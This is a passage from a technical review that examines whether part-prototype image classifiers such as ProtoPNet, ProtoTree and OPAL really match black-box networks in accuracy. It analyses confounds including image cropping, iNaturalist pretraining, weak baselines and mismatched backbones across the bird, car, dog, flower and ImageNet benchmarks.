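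The scoring-sheet argument doesn't apply to ProtoTree, because averaging trees does not produce one larger tree. A user has to follow a separate path through each tree, and the paths can end at different species. Nauta and colleagues calculate that five trees for birds require at most 45 decisions for one prediction, because the longest path in each tree has nine decisions. That is far fewer than the 2,000 comparisons in a single ProtoPNet.

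The limit of 45 holds only if each tree follows a single path instead of using soft routing. Switching to a single path barely affects the accuracy of one tree, but Nauta and colleagues don't report the accuracy of five single-path trees combined. Most leaves that remain after pruning give nearly all the probability to one species, so averaging the five trees would be close to a majority vote. An uncertain tree would then count as much as a certain one, and the ensemble could lose some of its accuracy gain.

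A better single network can sometimes match or beat an ensemble. One TesNet with DenseNet-121 reaches 84.8% accuracy on cropped birds, the same as an ensemble of three ProtoPNets, with a third of the prototypes. On cars, one ST-ProtoPNet with DenseNet-161 reaches 92.7%, higher than an ensemble of five ProtoTrees or five ProtoPools, but it has 1,960 prototypes, about twice as many as either ensemble.

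## Are the comparisons with black boxes fair?

Comparing an ensemble of prototype networks with a single black box is an uneven comparison, which is easy to see in a results table. Differences in how researchers crop the images, pretrain the backbone or train the baseline are harder to spot, and some of them change accuracy by more than the prototype layer does. Such a choice distorts the accuracy gap if it applies to only one network or helps one more than the other, but not if it affects both equally.

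### Cropped and full images

In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues crop every bird picture to its annotated bounding box. They also trained three ProtoPNets on full images:

| Backbone | Cropped | Full | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 72.7 | −5.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 74.4 | −5.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 75.7 | −4.4 |

Cropping removes the background and enlarges the bird. A bird that takes up half the width and half the height of a picture covers about 12 of the 49 cells in the feature grid. After cropping, it covers nearly all of them, and small marks such as an eye stripe are easier to separate from their surroundings.

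Black boxes also lose accuracy on full images, but apparently less than ProtoPNets do. Chen and colleagues give no full-image baselines, but Donnelly and colleagues report full-image results for both kinds of network, with the same six backbones. Compared with the 2019 results on cropped images, the black boxes are on average 3.4 points less accurate and the ProtoPNets 5.4 points less accurate. ProtoPNet's mean accuracy is therefore 0.8 points below the black boxes' on cropped bird images and 2.8 points below on full images.

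The two papers differ in more than cropping, so some of this 2-point change may have other causes. The direction is plausible, though, because ProtoPNet counts only the best match anywhere in the picture, and a full picture has more background patches that could match a prototype by accident. The full-image results are also more relevant to someone identifying a bird in a new photograph, because new photographs don't come with annotated boxes.

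Cropping also makes it hard to compare prototype networks with each other. Carretero and colleagues crop the bird images for both training and testing OPAL, and cite ProtoTree as one precedent for this. But Nauta and colleagues used crops only to train ProtoTree, and tested it on whole images. OPAL's lead over ProtoTree on birds is 3.4 points, which is less than ProtoPNet gained from cropping on each of the three backbones above.

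### Pretraining on iNaturalist

For birds, ProtoTree and ProtoPool both use a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, so the backbone was trained to distinguish species, including birds, before any training on CUB. For cars, both start from ImageNet weights.

The original papers' main results don't include the same ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights on birds. However, they or later papers give results for ResNet-34 and ResNet-152, which are smaller and larger networks of the same family:

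| Network | ResNet-34, ImageNet | ResNet-152, ImageNet | ResNet-50, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, full images | 72.4 | 74.3 | 81.1 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet, full images | 76.8 | 79.6 | 86.4 |
| ST-ProtoPNet, full images | 78.2 | 81.2 | 88.0 |
| ProtoPool, cropped images | 80.3 | 81.5 | 85.5 |
| ProtoTree | 70.1 | 71.2 | 82.2 |

Every network is more accurate with the iNaturalist ResNet-50 than with the much larger ResNet-152. The difference is 4.0 points for ProtoPool, 6.8 for each of the three ProtoPNet variants and 11.0 for ProtoTree. ProtoTree's ImageNet results come from *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, which lists 68.7% to 73.2% across five backbones. Nauta and colleagues didn't produce these results, and better tuning might have raised them, so 11 points is probably an overestimate.

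ResNet-50 has no advantage of its own. On cars, where Rymarczyk and colleagues used ImageNet weights for every backbone, ProtoPool reached 88.9% accuracy with ResNet-50 and 89.3% with ResNet-34.

The matched baseline would be a plain classifier on the same iNaturalist backbone, but the main results for ProtoTree and ProtoPool don't include one. If iNaturalist weights help a plain network as much as they help ProtoPNet (6.8 points), the plain ResNet-152 in the comparison by Donnelly and colleagues would rise from 79.2% to about 86% on full images. That would be almost 4 points above ProtoTree and about level with Deformable ProtoPNet, whose published lead on this backbone is 7.7 points. This rough estimate could easily be wrong by a few points, but it suggests that most of this lead comes from pretraining.

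### Shared pictures

Pretraining could also help more directly if some CUB test pictures were in the pretraining data. Both CUB and ImageNet consist of photographs from the web, and ImageNet includes some of the same kinds of birds. A backbone trained on a test picture might have learned features that suit it unusually well, even though ImageNet's labels are often broader than a species.

Neither Nauta and colleagues nor Carretero and colleagues mention looking for shared pictures, and Carretero and colleagues say they filtered out no samples. If the number of duplicates were known, it would put a limit on their effect. A network would gain one percentage point if it classified 58 more of the 5,794 test pictures correctly because its backbone had already been trained on them.

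Such an overlap would inflate the accuracy of both plain and prototype networks when they start from the same weights, so it should have little effect on the difference in accuracy between them. It could matter more when one network starts from ImageNet and the other from iNaturalist, because the two collections may contain different CUB pictures.

### Larger pictures and finer grids

Most prototype networks use images of 224 × 224 pixels, and Nauta and colleagues restrict their table to black boxes that do the same. The best of these is 87.5% accurate on birds. They note in a footnote that networks using larger images, such as 448 × 448 pixels, reach up to 90.4%. A single ProtoTree is 5.3 points less accurate than the best black box in the table and 8.2 points less accurate than the best one using larger images.

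The 2.9-point gap between the two black boxes doesn't isolate the effect of picture size, because the networks also have different designs. But there is good reason to expect larger pictures to help somewhat. A 448-pixel picture has four times as many pixels as a 224-pixel one, and an unchanged backbone turns it into a grid of 14 × 14 cells instead of 7 × 7, so a beak and an eye stripe that shared one cell could fall in separate cells.

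Using 224-pixel images for both networks is fair, but it doesn't show how the accuracy gap would change at 448. Prototype networks might gain more from the larger size because they rely on small regions, or less because a finer grid gives each prototype more chances of a false match. Nauta and colleagues report no results at 448 pixels for either ProtoTree or a plain ResNet-50.

PIP-Net has a similar mismatch even though its pictures are 224 pixels wide. Its modified ConvNeXt-Tiny produces a 26 × 26 grid of cells, but Carretero and colleagues compare it with a standard ConvNeXt-Tiny. A matched baseline would use the finer grid too.

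### Choosing a model on the test images

Test accuracy goes up and down from one training epoch to the next, so a researcher who measures it after every epoch and reports the highest value will overstate how well the network does on new images. Using test accuracy to choose learning rates or the number of prototypes has the same effect.

An accuracy of 80% on the CUB test set has a sampling error of about 0.53 points, so the best result among ten equally good networks with independent errors would overstate its network's true accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Real networks tend to fail on the same pictures, which makes the effect smaller. In the ProtoPNeXt experiments, choosing networks by test accuracy instead of validation accuracy raised the best result by 0.6 points on ResNet-50 and 0.2 on DenseNet-161.

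These amounts are small compared with the effects of cropping or pretraining, but they are as large as many of the leads that papers report. The distortion affects the gap if researchers try many versions of their own network and only one of the baseline. Carretero and colleagues avoid the problem by holding out a fifth of the training images to choose the final network. This leaves about 24 training images per bird species instead of 30, so all their accuracies may be slightly lower than those of researchers who trained on the full set.

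### What happens when the baseline improves

Researchers often compare a new prototype network with black-box accuracies from an earlier paper. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* retrained the plain networks, which were then more accurate than the 2019 ProtoPNets on all five backbones. These results also affect how ProtoPNet's successors compare with black boxes. On birds, the retrained ResNet-152 reached 86.2% accuracy, the DenseNet-121 84.1% and the DenseNet-161 85.9%. The learning rate started at 0.001 and was divided by ten every 30 epochs.

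The next table gives the mean accuracy gap over these five backbones, first against the baselines earlier researchers used and then against the retrained networks. The prototype networks' accuracies are the published figures for cropped bird images.

| Network | Gap to earlier baselines | Gap to retrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | −1.2 | −4.8 |
| TesNet | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | +4.1 | +0.5 |

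Retraining raised the plain networks' accuracy by 3.6 points on average, which puts TesNet slightly behind them and removes most of ST-ProtoPNet's lead. On ResNet-152, ST-ProtoPNet is 2.1 points less accurate than the retrained network. The second column shows that the leads in the first depend on baselines that a simple recipe can beat, but it isn't a matched comparison either, because the training recipes differ and the cropping may too.

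### How OPAL works

OPAL (Orthonormal Prototype Alignment Learning) has some of the strongest published results against black boxes, so its baselines are worth checking closely. Carretero and colleagues designed it to solve what they call a moving target problem. In networks such as ProtoPNet, the prototypes and the features change at the same time, and extra loss terms have to keep the prototypes from becoming identical. OPAL fixes the prototypes before training, so only the features have to adapt.

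OPAL turns each picture into a vector *z* of length 1 with five channels per class, or 1,000 for 200 bird species. It compares *z* with each class's fixed anchor *a*, which has the value 1/√5 (about 0.45) in the class's own channels and 0 elsewhere. The class score is the negative distance between the two vectors:

score = −‖*z* − *a*‖ = −√(2 − 2 *z* · *a*)

The second form holds because both vectors have length 1. Suppose *z* is 0.4 in all five of the scarlet tanager's channels. Then *z* · *a* is 5 × 0.4 × 0.447 = 0.89, and the score is −0.46. If *z* is 0.3 in one of the cardinal's five channels and 0 in the other four, the product is 0.13 and the score is −1.32, so the network predicts a tanager.

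The prototypes are single channels because they must be orthogonal and have no negative entries. Carretero and colleagues rule out negative entries because *z* has none after the softmax and max pooling. Two vectors without negative entries can be orthogonal only if they share no nonzero channel. With 1,000 prototypes and 1,000 channels, each prototype must therefore have exactly one nonzero channel, which no other prototype shares.

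Training has a single stage and uses only cross-entropy. The explanation is the five places in the image where the predicted class's channels reached their highest values.

### The 45 comparisons

Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL on five datasets with nine convolutional backbones, three sizes each of ResNet, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet-V2. They trained two versions of each backbone, one with an ordinary linear last layer and one with OPAL, using the same settings and three random seeds.

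OPAL was more accurate in 37 of the 45 comparisons, tied in two and was less accurate in six, by at most 1.0 point. The average gain was 2.94 points, but it was very uneven:

| Dataset | Mean gain | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | +4.5 | +1.4 | +8.2 |
| Cars | +7.6 | +2.4 | +12.4 |
| Cats and dogs (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | +1.1 | −0.2 | +2.5 |
| Stanford Dogs | +1.1 | −0.5 | +2.4 |
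| Flowers | +0.4 | −1.0 | +1.7 |

Birds and cars account for more than four fifths of the total gain. On the other three datasets, the average gain is 0.9 points.

The baselines for birds and cars are weak by comparison with plain networks that other researchers have trained:

| Dataset and backbone | Plain, in the OPAL paper | With OPAL | Plain, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 84.5 (*ProtoQuant*) |
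| Birds, ResNet-152 | 76.0 | 80.7 | 81.5 (Chen), 86.2 (*Post-hoc*) |
| Birds, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2 | 85.6 | 88.4 (*ProtoQuant*) |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 71.9 | 84.3 | 89.0 (*ProtoQuant*) |
| Cars, ResNet-152 | 73.7 | 85.1 | 92.8 (Jiaqi Wang) |
| Cars, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.8 | 90.3 | 92.4 (*ProtoQuant*) |

In every row, OPAL beats its own baseline but is less accurate than the plain networks trained elsewhere. The largest difference between baselines is on cars with ResNet-152, where the plain network by Jiaqi Wang and colleagues is 19 points more accurate than the one by Carretero and colleagues. Only Wang's group cropped the car images, but cropping can explain only a small part of the difference, since TesNet's published results suggest that it adds about 1 to 2 points on cars. On birds, the plain ResNet-34 in the post-hoc work is almost 10 points more accurate than OPAL's ResNet-50 baseline,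 even though it is a smaller network.

The ConvNeXt results also suggest a training problem. The plain ConvNeXt-Base scores 82.1% on both birds and cars, well below the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny. A copying error is unlikely, because the detailed results repeat both values and ConvNeXt-Small shows a similar drop, with 81.7% on birds and 83.9% on cars.

The most likely cause is how the networks were trained. Carretero and colleagues trained every network for 30 epochs with the Adam optimiser at a fixed learning rate of 0.0001. With a fifth of the bird pictures held out and 64 pictures per step, that comes to about 2,250 updates. Because the learning rate is fixed, the network has no final phase of small adjustments. They report neither longer training runs nor a separate search for settings that suit a plain network.

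### Does OPAL simply train better?

The same results can also be read more favorably. The comparison is equal in that both networks had the same backbone, pretrained weights, pictures, number of epochs and learning rate. OPAL was more accurate in all 18 comparisons on birds and cars, by margins far larger than the variation between seeds. OPAL's last stage adds an average of only 2.4% to the backbone's parameters, so extra capacity is an unlikely explanation. With OPAL, the larger ConvNeXts are also at least as accurate as the smaller ones, as one would expect. Someone with time for only 30 epochs and no tuning would be better off with OPAL than with an ordinary last layer.

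That is a real advantage, but it is an advantage in training, and prototypes may not be the reason for it. The scoring formula has an unusual property that could explain part of it. OPAL's scores range only from −√2 to 0. Even if an image matches its anchor perfectly and is at right angles to the other 199, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of just

1 / (1 + 199 × e^−√2) ≈ 2%

The prediction is still correct, because every other class has an even lower probability. But the cross-entropy loss can never fall below about 3.9, whereas an ordinary last layer can bring it close to zero on the training pictures, which then contribute little to further learning. In OPAL, the training pictures keep pulling the features towards the anchors, which may work somewhat like label smoothing.

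The limit may also affect which version of a network Carretero and colleagues keep, because they choose the one with the lowest cross-entropy on the validation pictures. An ordinary classifier can become more accurate while also becoming overconfident in its mistakes, which raises this loss, so they might keep a version from too early in training. OPAL cannot become overconfident in this way. Choosing by validation accuracy instead would be a simple way to test for this effect, but the paper doesn't include that test.

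Accuracy under this recipe is sensitive to how the network computes its scores. With the same ConvNeXt-Tiny and anchors, replacing the ordinary distance with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how two probability distributions differ, lowers accuracy from 85.6% to 76.7% on birds and from 90.3% to 80.8% on cars. A poor match between an ordinary last layer and the recipe could therefore plausibly lower accuracy by several points too.

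A better baseline for measuring the effect of the prototypes would keep the anchors but omit the parts that tie each prototype to one place. OPAL's ablation includes such a network with ConvNeXt-Tiny, and full OPAL came within a point of its accuracy on both birds and cars. The ablation supports parity more strongly than the 45 comparisons support superiority.

### Copied figures and mixed backbones

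Carretero and colleagues also compare OPAL with eight earlier prototype networks. They write that using ConvNeXt-Tiny allows "direct backbone-aligned comparisons", but that is true of only three of the eight. They took most of the birds and cars results from earlier publications, and matching those results to their sources reveals the backbones:

| Network | Birds | Cars | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
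| Plain baseline | 84.2 | 87.8 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 86.1 | ResNet-34 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7 | 86.4 | ResNet-34 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2 | 86.6 | ResNet-50 (iNaturalist for birds) |
| ProtoPool | 85.5 | 88.9 | ResNet-50 (iNaturalist for birds) |
| TesNet | 84.6 | 92.6 | Probably DenseNet-161 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 88.2 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
| MCPNet | 83.5 | 83.2 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
| LucidPPN | 81.5 | 91.6 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
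| OPAL | 85.6 | 90.3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |

MCPNet, a 2024 network, takes its prototypes from several layers of the backbone. TesNet's entry for cars is uncertain because the ProtoPool paper lists the same 92.6% for ResNet-34.

The OPAL paper compares each network's accuracy with that of a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny, which is misleading for the older networks. ProtoPNet appears to lose 5.0 points on birds, but its gap to a plain ResNet-34 was 3.1 points in 2019. On cars, it appears to lose only 1.7 points, but the plain ResNet-34 that Jiaqi Wang and colleagues trained was 6.5 points more accurate than ProtoPNet. ProtoPool appears to gain 1.3 points on birds, but it used iNaturalist weights, while the ConvNeXt-Tiny used ImageNet weights.

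Mixing backbones also affects the ranking of the prototype networks. Four of them have results with ResNet-50:

| Network with ResNet-50 | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| OPAL | 80.8 | 84.3 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2 | 86.6 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5 | 88.9 |

OPAL leads all three with ConvNeXt-Tiny in the larger table, but is last on both datasets here. On birds, the iNaturalist weights help ProtoTree and ProtoPool. On cars, both start from ImageNet weights, as OPAL does, so pretraining on animals can't explain OPAL's last place there. Training time might, since Nauta and colleagues trained ProtoTree on cars for 500 epochs. The short training recipe that weakens OPAL's baselines may well lower OPAL's own accuracy too.

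### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To measure what prototypes do to accuracy, researchers would need to keep these things the same for both networks:

- the backbone, including the fineness of its feature grid
- the pretrained weights
- the pictures, with the same size and the same cropping in training and testing
- the split into training, validation and test images, with every choice made on the validation images
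- the effort spent on tuning, with a separate search for each network instead of one shared set of settings
- helpful changes that don't depend on prototypes, such as OPAL's anchors
- the number of networks whose scores are combined

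## Do the results hold on ImageNet and beyond birds and cars?

Researchers have rarely tested part-prototype networks on the full ImageNet-1K set. According to *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, no earlier prototype paper had done so by 2024. In *InfoDisent*, Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024) also note that these results are missing and attribute this to poor performance. Rymarczyk has direct experience with such networks, having led the work on ProtoPShare and ProtoPool. PIP-Net has a result on PartImageNet, but choosing among that dataset's 158 classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000.

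The post-hoc paper partly fills this gap by rerunning the released code of four prototype networks on ImageNet, using a pretrained ResNet-34 and changing the numbers of classes and prototypes. The plain ResNet-34 reaches 75.1% accuracy, ProtoPNet 65.5% and Deformable ProtoPNet 63.4%. TesNet and ProtoPool ran out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card, even when processing one image at a time. The rerun did not include ProtoTree, ProtoPShare or PIP-Net, and neither the InfoDisent paper nor the OPAL paper gives ImageNet accuracies for them.

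ProtoPNet's gap of −9.6 points means about 4,800 more mistakes on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On birds, its gap with the same backbone was only −3.1 to −3.6 points. The larger gap on ImageNet can't be due to chance, but it might be due to poor training settings. The post-hoc paper doesn't mention a new search for learning rates or loss weights, and the original settings were meant for 200 bird species. The plain ResNet-34 also had an advantage because it had already finished training on ImageNet, while the prototype networks had to learn a new way of classifying.

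Deformable ProtoPNet's result also suggests that the settings affected accuracy on ImageNet. With ResNet-34 on uncropped bird images, it was 4.4 points more accurate than ProtoPNet and slightly more accurate than the black box, but on ImageNet it was 2.1 points less accurate than ProtoPNet.

### What makes ImageNet harder

With 10,000 prototypes for ImageNet, ProtoPNet's last layer grows from 400,000 weights to 10 million, almost half as many parameters as all of ResNet-34. Projection also becomes slow, because each round processes 1.28 million training images instead of about 6,000. If the network compares every patch with every prototype, the number of comparisons grows about a thousandfold. But each class has around 1,280 training images instead of 30, so a prototype is more likely to be close to a real patch, and projection may reduce accuracy less than it does on birds.

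TesNet's memory problem probably comes from the loss that pushes classes apart, which compares the subspaces of every pair of classes. With 128-dimensional prototypes, each subspace corresponds to a 128 × 128 matrix. If the code holds the differences for all ordered pairs in memory at once, it needs about 2.6 GB for 200 classes but 66 GB for 1,000. A smaller batch of images doesn't help, because the calculation involves only prototypes. The same distances can be computed from the inner products between prototypes, which would take up about 0.4 GB, so the problem is probably in the code rather than the design.

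The variety of ImageNet's classes is harder to handle through programming. Unlike bird species, the classes share no set of parts. They include dog breeds, mushrooms, military vehicles and thatch, a texture with no obvious parts. Surroundings also matter more, so a background prototype, which would count as a fault in a bird classifier, can be a reasonable clue on ImageNet. In one of Struski and colleagues' examples, the evidence for an agaric mushroom includes the mossy ground as well as its cap and stem.

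### Splitting a trained classifier into prototypes

The post-hoc method avoids the accuracy problem by leaving the trained network as it is. An ordinary classifier has one weight vector *v* for each class. It multiplies *v* by the feature vector at each cell and averages the results to get the class score. The method splits *v* into a few prototypes that add up to it exactly:

*v* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ

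Averaging and multiplication are both linear, so the contributions of the *k* prototypes add up to the original class score. Each prototype also has a heat map showing where in the image its contribution comes from.

To find the prototypes for a class, the method collects the feature vectors of the class's training images in a matrix *F*. It then uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product is close to *F*. One contains *k* typical feature patterns, and the other records how strongly each pattern appears in each cell. Because the patterns cannot cancel each other out, they tend to be recognisable parts. With three patterns per bird species, the method found heads, bellies and wings.

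Next, the method scales the patterns so that their sum is as close as possible to *v*. A few patterns can't reproduce a vector of 512 numbers, so there is a remainder. Finally, the method divides this remainder among the prototypes, choosing shares whose heat maps resemble those of the original patterns.

An example with invented numbers shows the steps. Let *v* be (3, 2, 1) and let the two patterns be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The best scaling factors are 3 and 1.5, which give a sum of (3, 1.5, 1.5) and leave a remainder of (0, 0.5, −0.5). If the second prototype takes the whole remainder, the prototypes are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 1). For an image with average features (2, 1, 1), they contribute 6 and 3, for a total of 9, which is also the original classifier's score.

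On ImageNet, most of what separates the classes is in the remainder, the part of *v* that the recognisable patterns don't capture. With three initial patterns per class, ResNet-34 reaches only 16.4% accuracy before the final step. Ten patterns raise this to 28.4%, still far below the full 75.1%.

The unchanged accuracy can't show that the prototypes are meaningful, because any set of vectors that adds up to *v*, even a random one, would preserve it. On birds, the evidence for their meaning is a consistency score, which averages 59% over five backbones, compared with 55% for TesNet. ImageNet has no matching part labels, so the post-hoc paper relies on example images instead. In one of them, the network misclassifies an oboe, and the three prototypes correspond roughly to the background, a long thin pipe and a trigger. Removing the pipe prototype's contribution corrects the prediction.

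The guarantee also applies only to classifiers that average features over cells. The paper's ViT-Base transformer normally classifies from a separate summary vector and reaches 80.7% accuracy. With averaged features it reaches 76.3%, and the prototypes preserve that accuracy, which is 4.4 points below the normal version.

EPIC, a method published in 2026, also keeps the original predictions. Carretero and colleagues describe it as remixing the channels of the last feature grid with a learned, invertible transformation. If the transformation multiplies the features by a matrix, multiplying the last layer's weights by the inverse matrix cancels the change. The class scores stay the same, but the remixed channels may be easier to interpret.

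### Retraining only the head

InfoDisent also freezes the backbone, but trains a new last stage, so its accuracy can change. It first applies an orthogonal matrix to the feature vector at every cell. This rotates the vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, and training looks for a rotation that makes each channel stand for one visual concept. For each channel *K*, the network then keeps only two values:

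pooled value = max(ReLU(*K*)) − max(ReLU(−*K*))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula subtracts the size of the most negative response from the highest positive response. A channel with extremes of 3.0 and −1.2 gets a value of 1.8, whatever the other cells contain. Finally, a linear layer without negative weights adds up the channels for each class.

A pooled value can be negative and lower a class score, although Struski and colleagues describe the reasoning as purely positive. They acknowledge that a decision isn't limited to a fixed number of prototypes. The five channels in an explanation may therefore leave out part of the sum.

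On ImageNet, InfoDisent loses 1.9 points of accuracy with ViT-B/16 and 2.0 with Swin-S, but only 0.1 with MaxViT. The MaxViT result fits Struski and colleagues' conclusion that InfoDisent matches the original models, but the other two losses are about ten times the sampling error on 50,000 images. They are still small for a method that reduces each channel to two cells. The backbone couldn't adapt to the new pooling, so training it as well might recover some of the lost accuracy.

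Explanations also seem harder to use on ImageNet. Struski and colleagues showed people explanations for the two highest-scoring classes and asked which class the network had chosen. Participants were right 64.7% of the time on birds and 59.3% on ImageNet, compared with 50% for guessing on either dataset.

### Training the whole network

Among part-prototype networks trained end to end, OPAL comes closest to matching a black-box network on ImageNet. Its accuracy is 76.1%, compared with 76.7% for the ConvNeXt-Tiny that Carretero and colleagues trained. Both networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and received the same further training.

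The baseline is weak, however. The plain ConvNeXt-Tiny reached 76.7%, while the model normally reaches about 82% on ImageNet, so the additional training seems to have made it several points worse. It is only 1.6 points ahead of the much older ResNet-34 in the post-hoc paper. The experiment shows that OPAL can handle 1,000 classes and perform about as well as a plain network trained with the same short recipe, but not that it can match a well-trained ConvNeXt-Tiny.

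The table brings the ImageNet results together. "Baseline" is the plain network used in the same paper.

| Method | Backbone | What training changes | Baseline | With prototypes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | ResNet-34 | Nothing | 75.1 | 75.1 | 0 |
| Post-hoc | ViT-Base, averaged features | Nothing | 76.3 | 76.3 | 0 |
| InfoDisent | ViT-B/16 | Last stage | 81.1 | 79.2 | −1.9 |
| InfoDisent | Swin-S | Last stage | 83.4 | 81.4 | −2.0 |
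| InfoDisent | MaxViT | Last stage | 83.4 | 83.3 | −0.1 |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Whole network | 76.7 | 76.1 | −0.6 |
| ProtoPNet (rerun) | ResNet-34 | Prototypes and backbone | 75.1 | 65.5 | −9.6 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet (rerun) | ResNet-34 | Prototypes and backbone | 75.1 | 63.4 | −11.7 |

The zero gaps follow from algebra, so they don't show that a network can learn to classify by parts without losing accuracy. Only the last three rows test that directly, and unsuitable settings or a weak baseline may have distorted all three results.

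Carretero and colleagues also tested OPAL on three smaller datasets outside fine-grained recognition. OPAL gains 0.3 points on Caltech-101 (everyday objects), 2.3 on SUN-397 (scenes) and 2.8 on DTD-47 (textures). One would expect matching object parts to add little or nothing on textures, so the result fits better with the idea that OPAL's fixed anchors improve this short training recipe.

### Dog breeds with matched backbones

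Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds, is a useful intermediate test between birds and ImageNet. The next table combines published accuracies on uncropped pictures. The rows for VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 come from the post-hoc paper, except for ST-ProtoPNet's 87.2%, which Chong Wang and colleagues reported. The other rows come from the InfoDisent paper.

| Backbone | Plain | ProtoPNet | TesNet | Deformable ProtoPNet | ST-ProtoPNet | InfoDisent |
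|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 82.4 | 73.6 | – | 77.9 | – | – |
| ResNet-34 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 81.2 | – | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 85.7 | – | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.2 | 76.2 | – | 86.5 | 87.2 | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 84.1 | 75.4 | 82.1 | – | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 85.1 | 77.3 | – | 83.7 | – | – |

ProtoPNet is less accurate than the plain network on every backbone, by 7.8 to 11.0 points. The average gap is 9.0 points, compared with 2.8 on uncropped birds. Even with VGG-19, where ProtoPNet seemed to have an advantage on birds, it is 8.8 points less accurate. Mismatched backbones can't explain these losses, because both networks in each row use the same backbone.

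Stanford Dogs probably favors the plain networks. Its pictures come from ImageNet, so a pretrained backbone has probably been trained on many of the test pictures, with their breeds as labels. A plain classifier needs only small changes to use the backbone's features, while ProtoPNet has to reorganize them around its prototypes and may lose some of this advantage.

ProtoPNet's successors avoid such a large loss. With ResNet-152, ST-ProtoPNet ties with the plain network and Deformable ProtoPNet is only 0.7 points behind. TesNet loses 1.7 to 3.3 points. All three compare features by inner product or angle instead of distance, the change that also raised accuracy most on birds. Since these networks also classify by matching parts, ProtoPNet's loss on dogs seems to come from its similarity measure and training.

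The table has its own weaknesses. The InfoDisent paper's plain accuracies for birds are identical to those that Donnelly and colleagues published, so its dog baselines may be copied from earlier work too. ST-ProtoPNet's low result with ResNet-50 is also unexplained, and is slightly worse than its result with the smaller ResNet-34.

### Where the largest gaps come from

Carretero and colleagues report much larger losses for some of the older networks. They compare all of them with a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny, on dogs and on Oxford Flowers, a set of 102 kinds of flowers:

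| Network | Dogs | Gap | Flowers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.3 | – | 95.6 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 77.4 | −7.9 | 92.1 | −3.5 |
| ProtoTree | 58.9 | −26.4 | 17.5 | −78.1 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.1 | −11.2 | 90.3 | −5.3 |
| ProtoPool | 71.7 | −13.6 | 92.7 | −2.9 |
| TesNet | 80.7 | −4.6 | 83.4 | −12.2 |
| PIP-Net | 80.8 | −4.5 | 91.8 | −3.8 |
| LucidPPN | 79.5 | −5.8 | 95.0 | −0.6 |
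| OPAL | 86.9 | +1.6 | 96.1 | +0.5 |

The source of these figures is only partly clear. Carretero and colleagues write that they took rivals' results from official code and, where available, from publications. PIP-Net's two accuracies appear, with the same standard deviations, in the first version of the LucidPPN paper from 2024. In that version, Pach and colleagues left the entries for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPShare and ProtoPool blank because their designers had not tested them on dogs or flowers. Carretero and colleagues cite the 2025 conference version for the same low ProtoTree performance, so Pach's group probably ran at least some of the missing tests. The OPAL paper doesn't name the backbones for these reruns.

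ProtoTree's 17.5% accuracy on flowers looks like a failed training run. The other prototype networks reach at least 83% on the same flowers, and ProtoTree itself reaches 82.2% on 200 bird species. One possible cause is the small official training set, which has only ten pictures per flower class, or about 1,000 in total. With a fixed number of epochs and the same batch size, the network gets about a sixth as many updates as it does on birds. Another possible cause is a tree that is too short, since ProtoTree also failed badly on birds when it had 128 leaves for 200 species. No published work has tested either explanation.

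The other networks also change order between datasets, which suggests that their settings didn't suit every dataset. ProtoPool is 5.7 points less accurate than ProtoPNet on dogs but slightly more accurate on flowers. TesNet is among the better older networks on dogs and the second worst on flowers. Its 80.7% on dogs is below all three of its accuracies in the InfoDisent paper, even though Carretero and colleagues crop their dog pictures, which should make the task easier.

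Mismatched backbones may explain most of the smaller gaps on flowers. In the OPAL paper, a plain ResNet-50 reaches 92.8% on that dataset. If ProtoPNet and ProtoPool also used a ResNet-50, comparing them with this baseline would shrink their gaps from 3.5 and 2.9 points to 0.7 and 0.1. On dogs, the same comparison would still leave ProtoPNet 3.9 points behind and ProtoPool 9.6.

OPAL's ablation is another reason to doubt that dogs and flowers are especially hard for prototypes. Adding max pooling and a channel softmax to a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny lowers accuracy by 5.1 points on dogs and 9.3 on flowers, much less than it does on birds and cars with the same training recipe.

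PIP-Net's results are easier to interpret because its backbone is also a ConvNeXt-Tiny. It trails the plain network by 4.5 points on dogs and 3.8 on flowers. On birds and cars, it nearly ties Carretero and colleagues' weak baselines but trails the stronger plain networks in *ProtoQuant* by similar margins. PIP-Net may therefore lose about 4 points on all four datasets.
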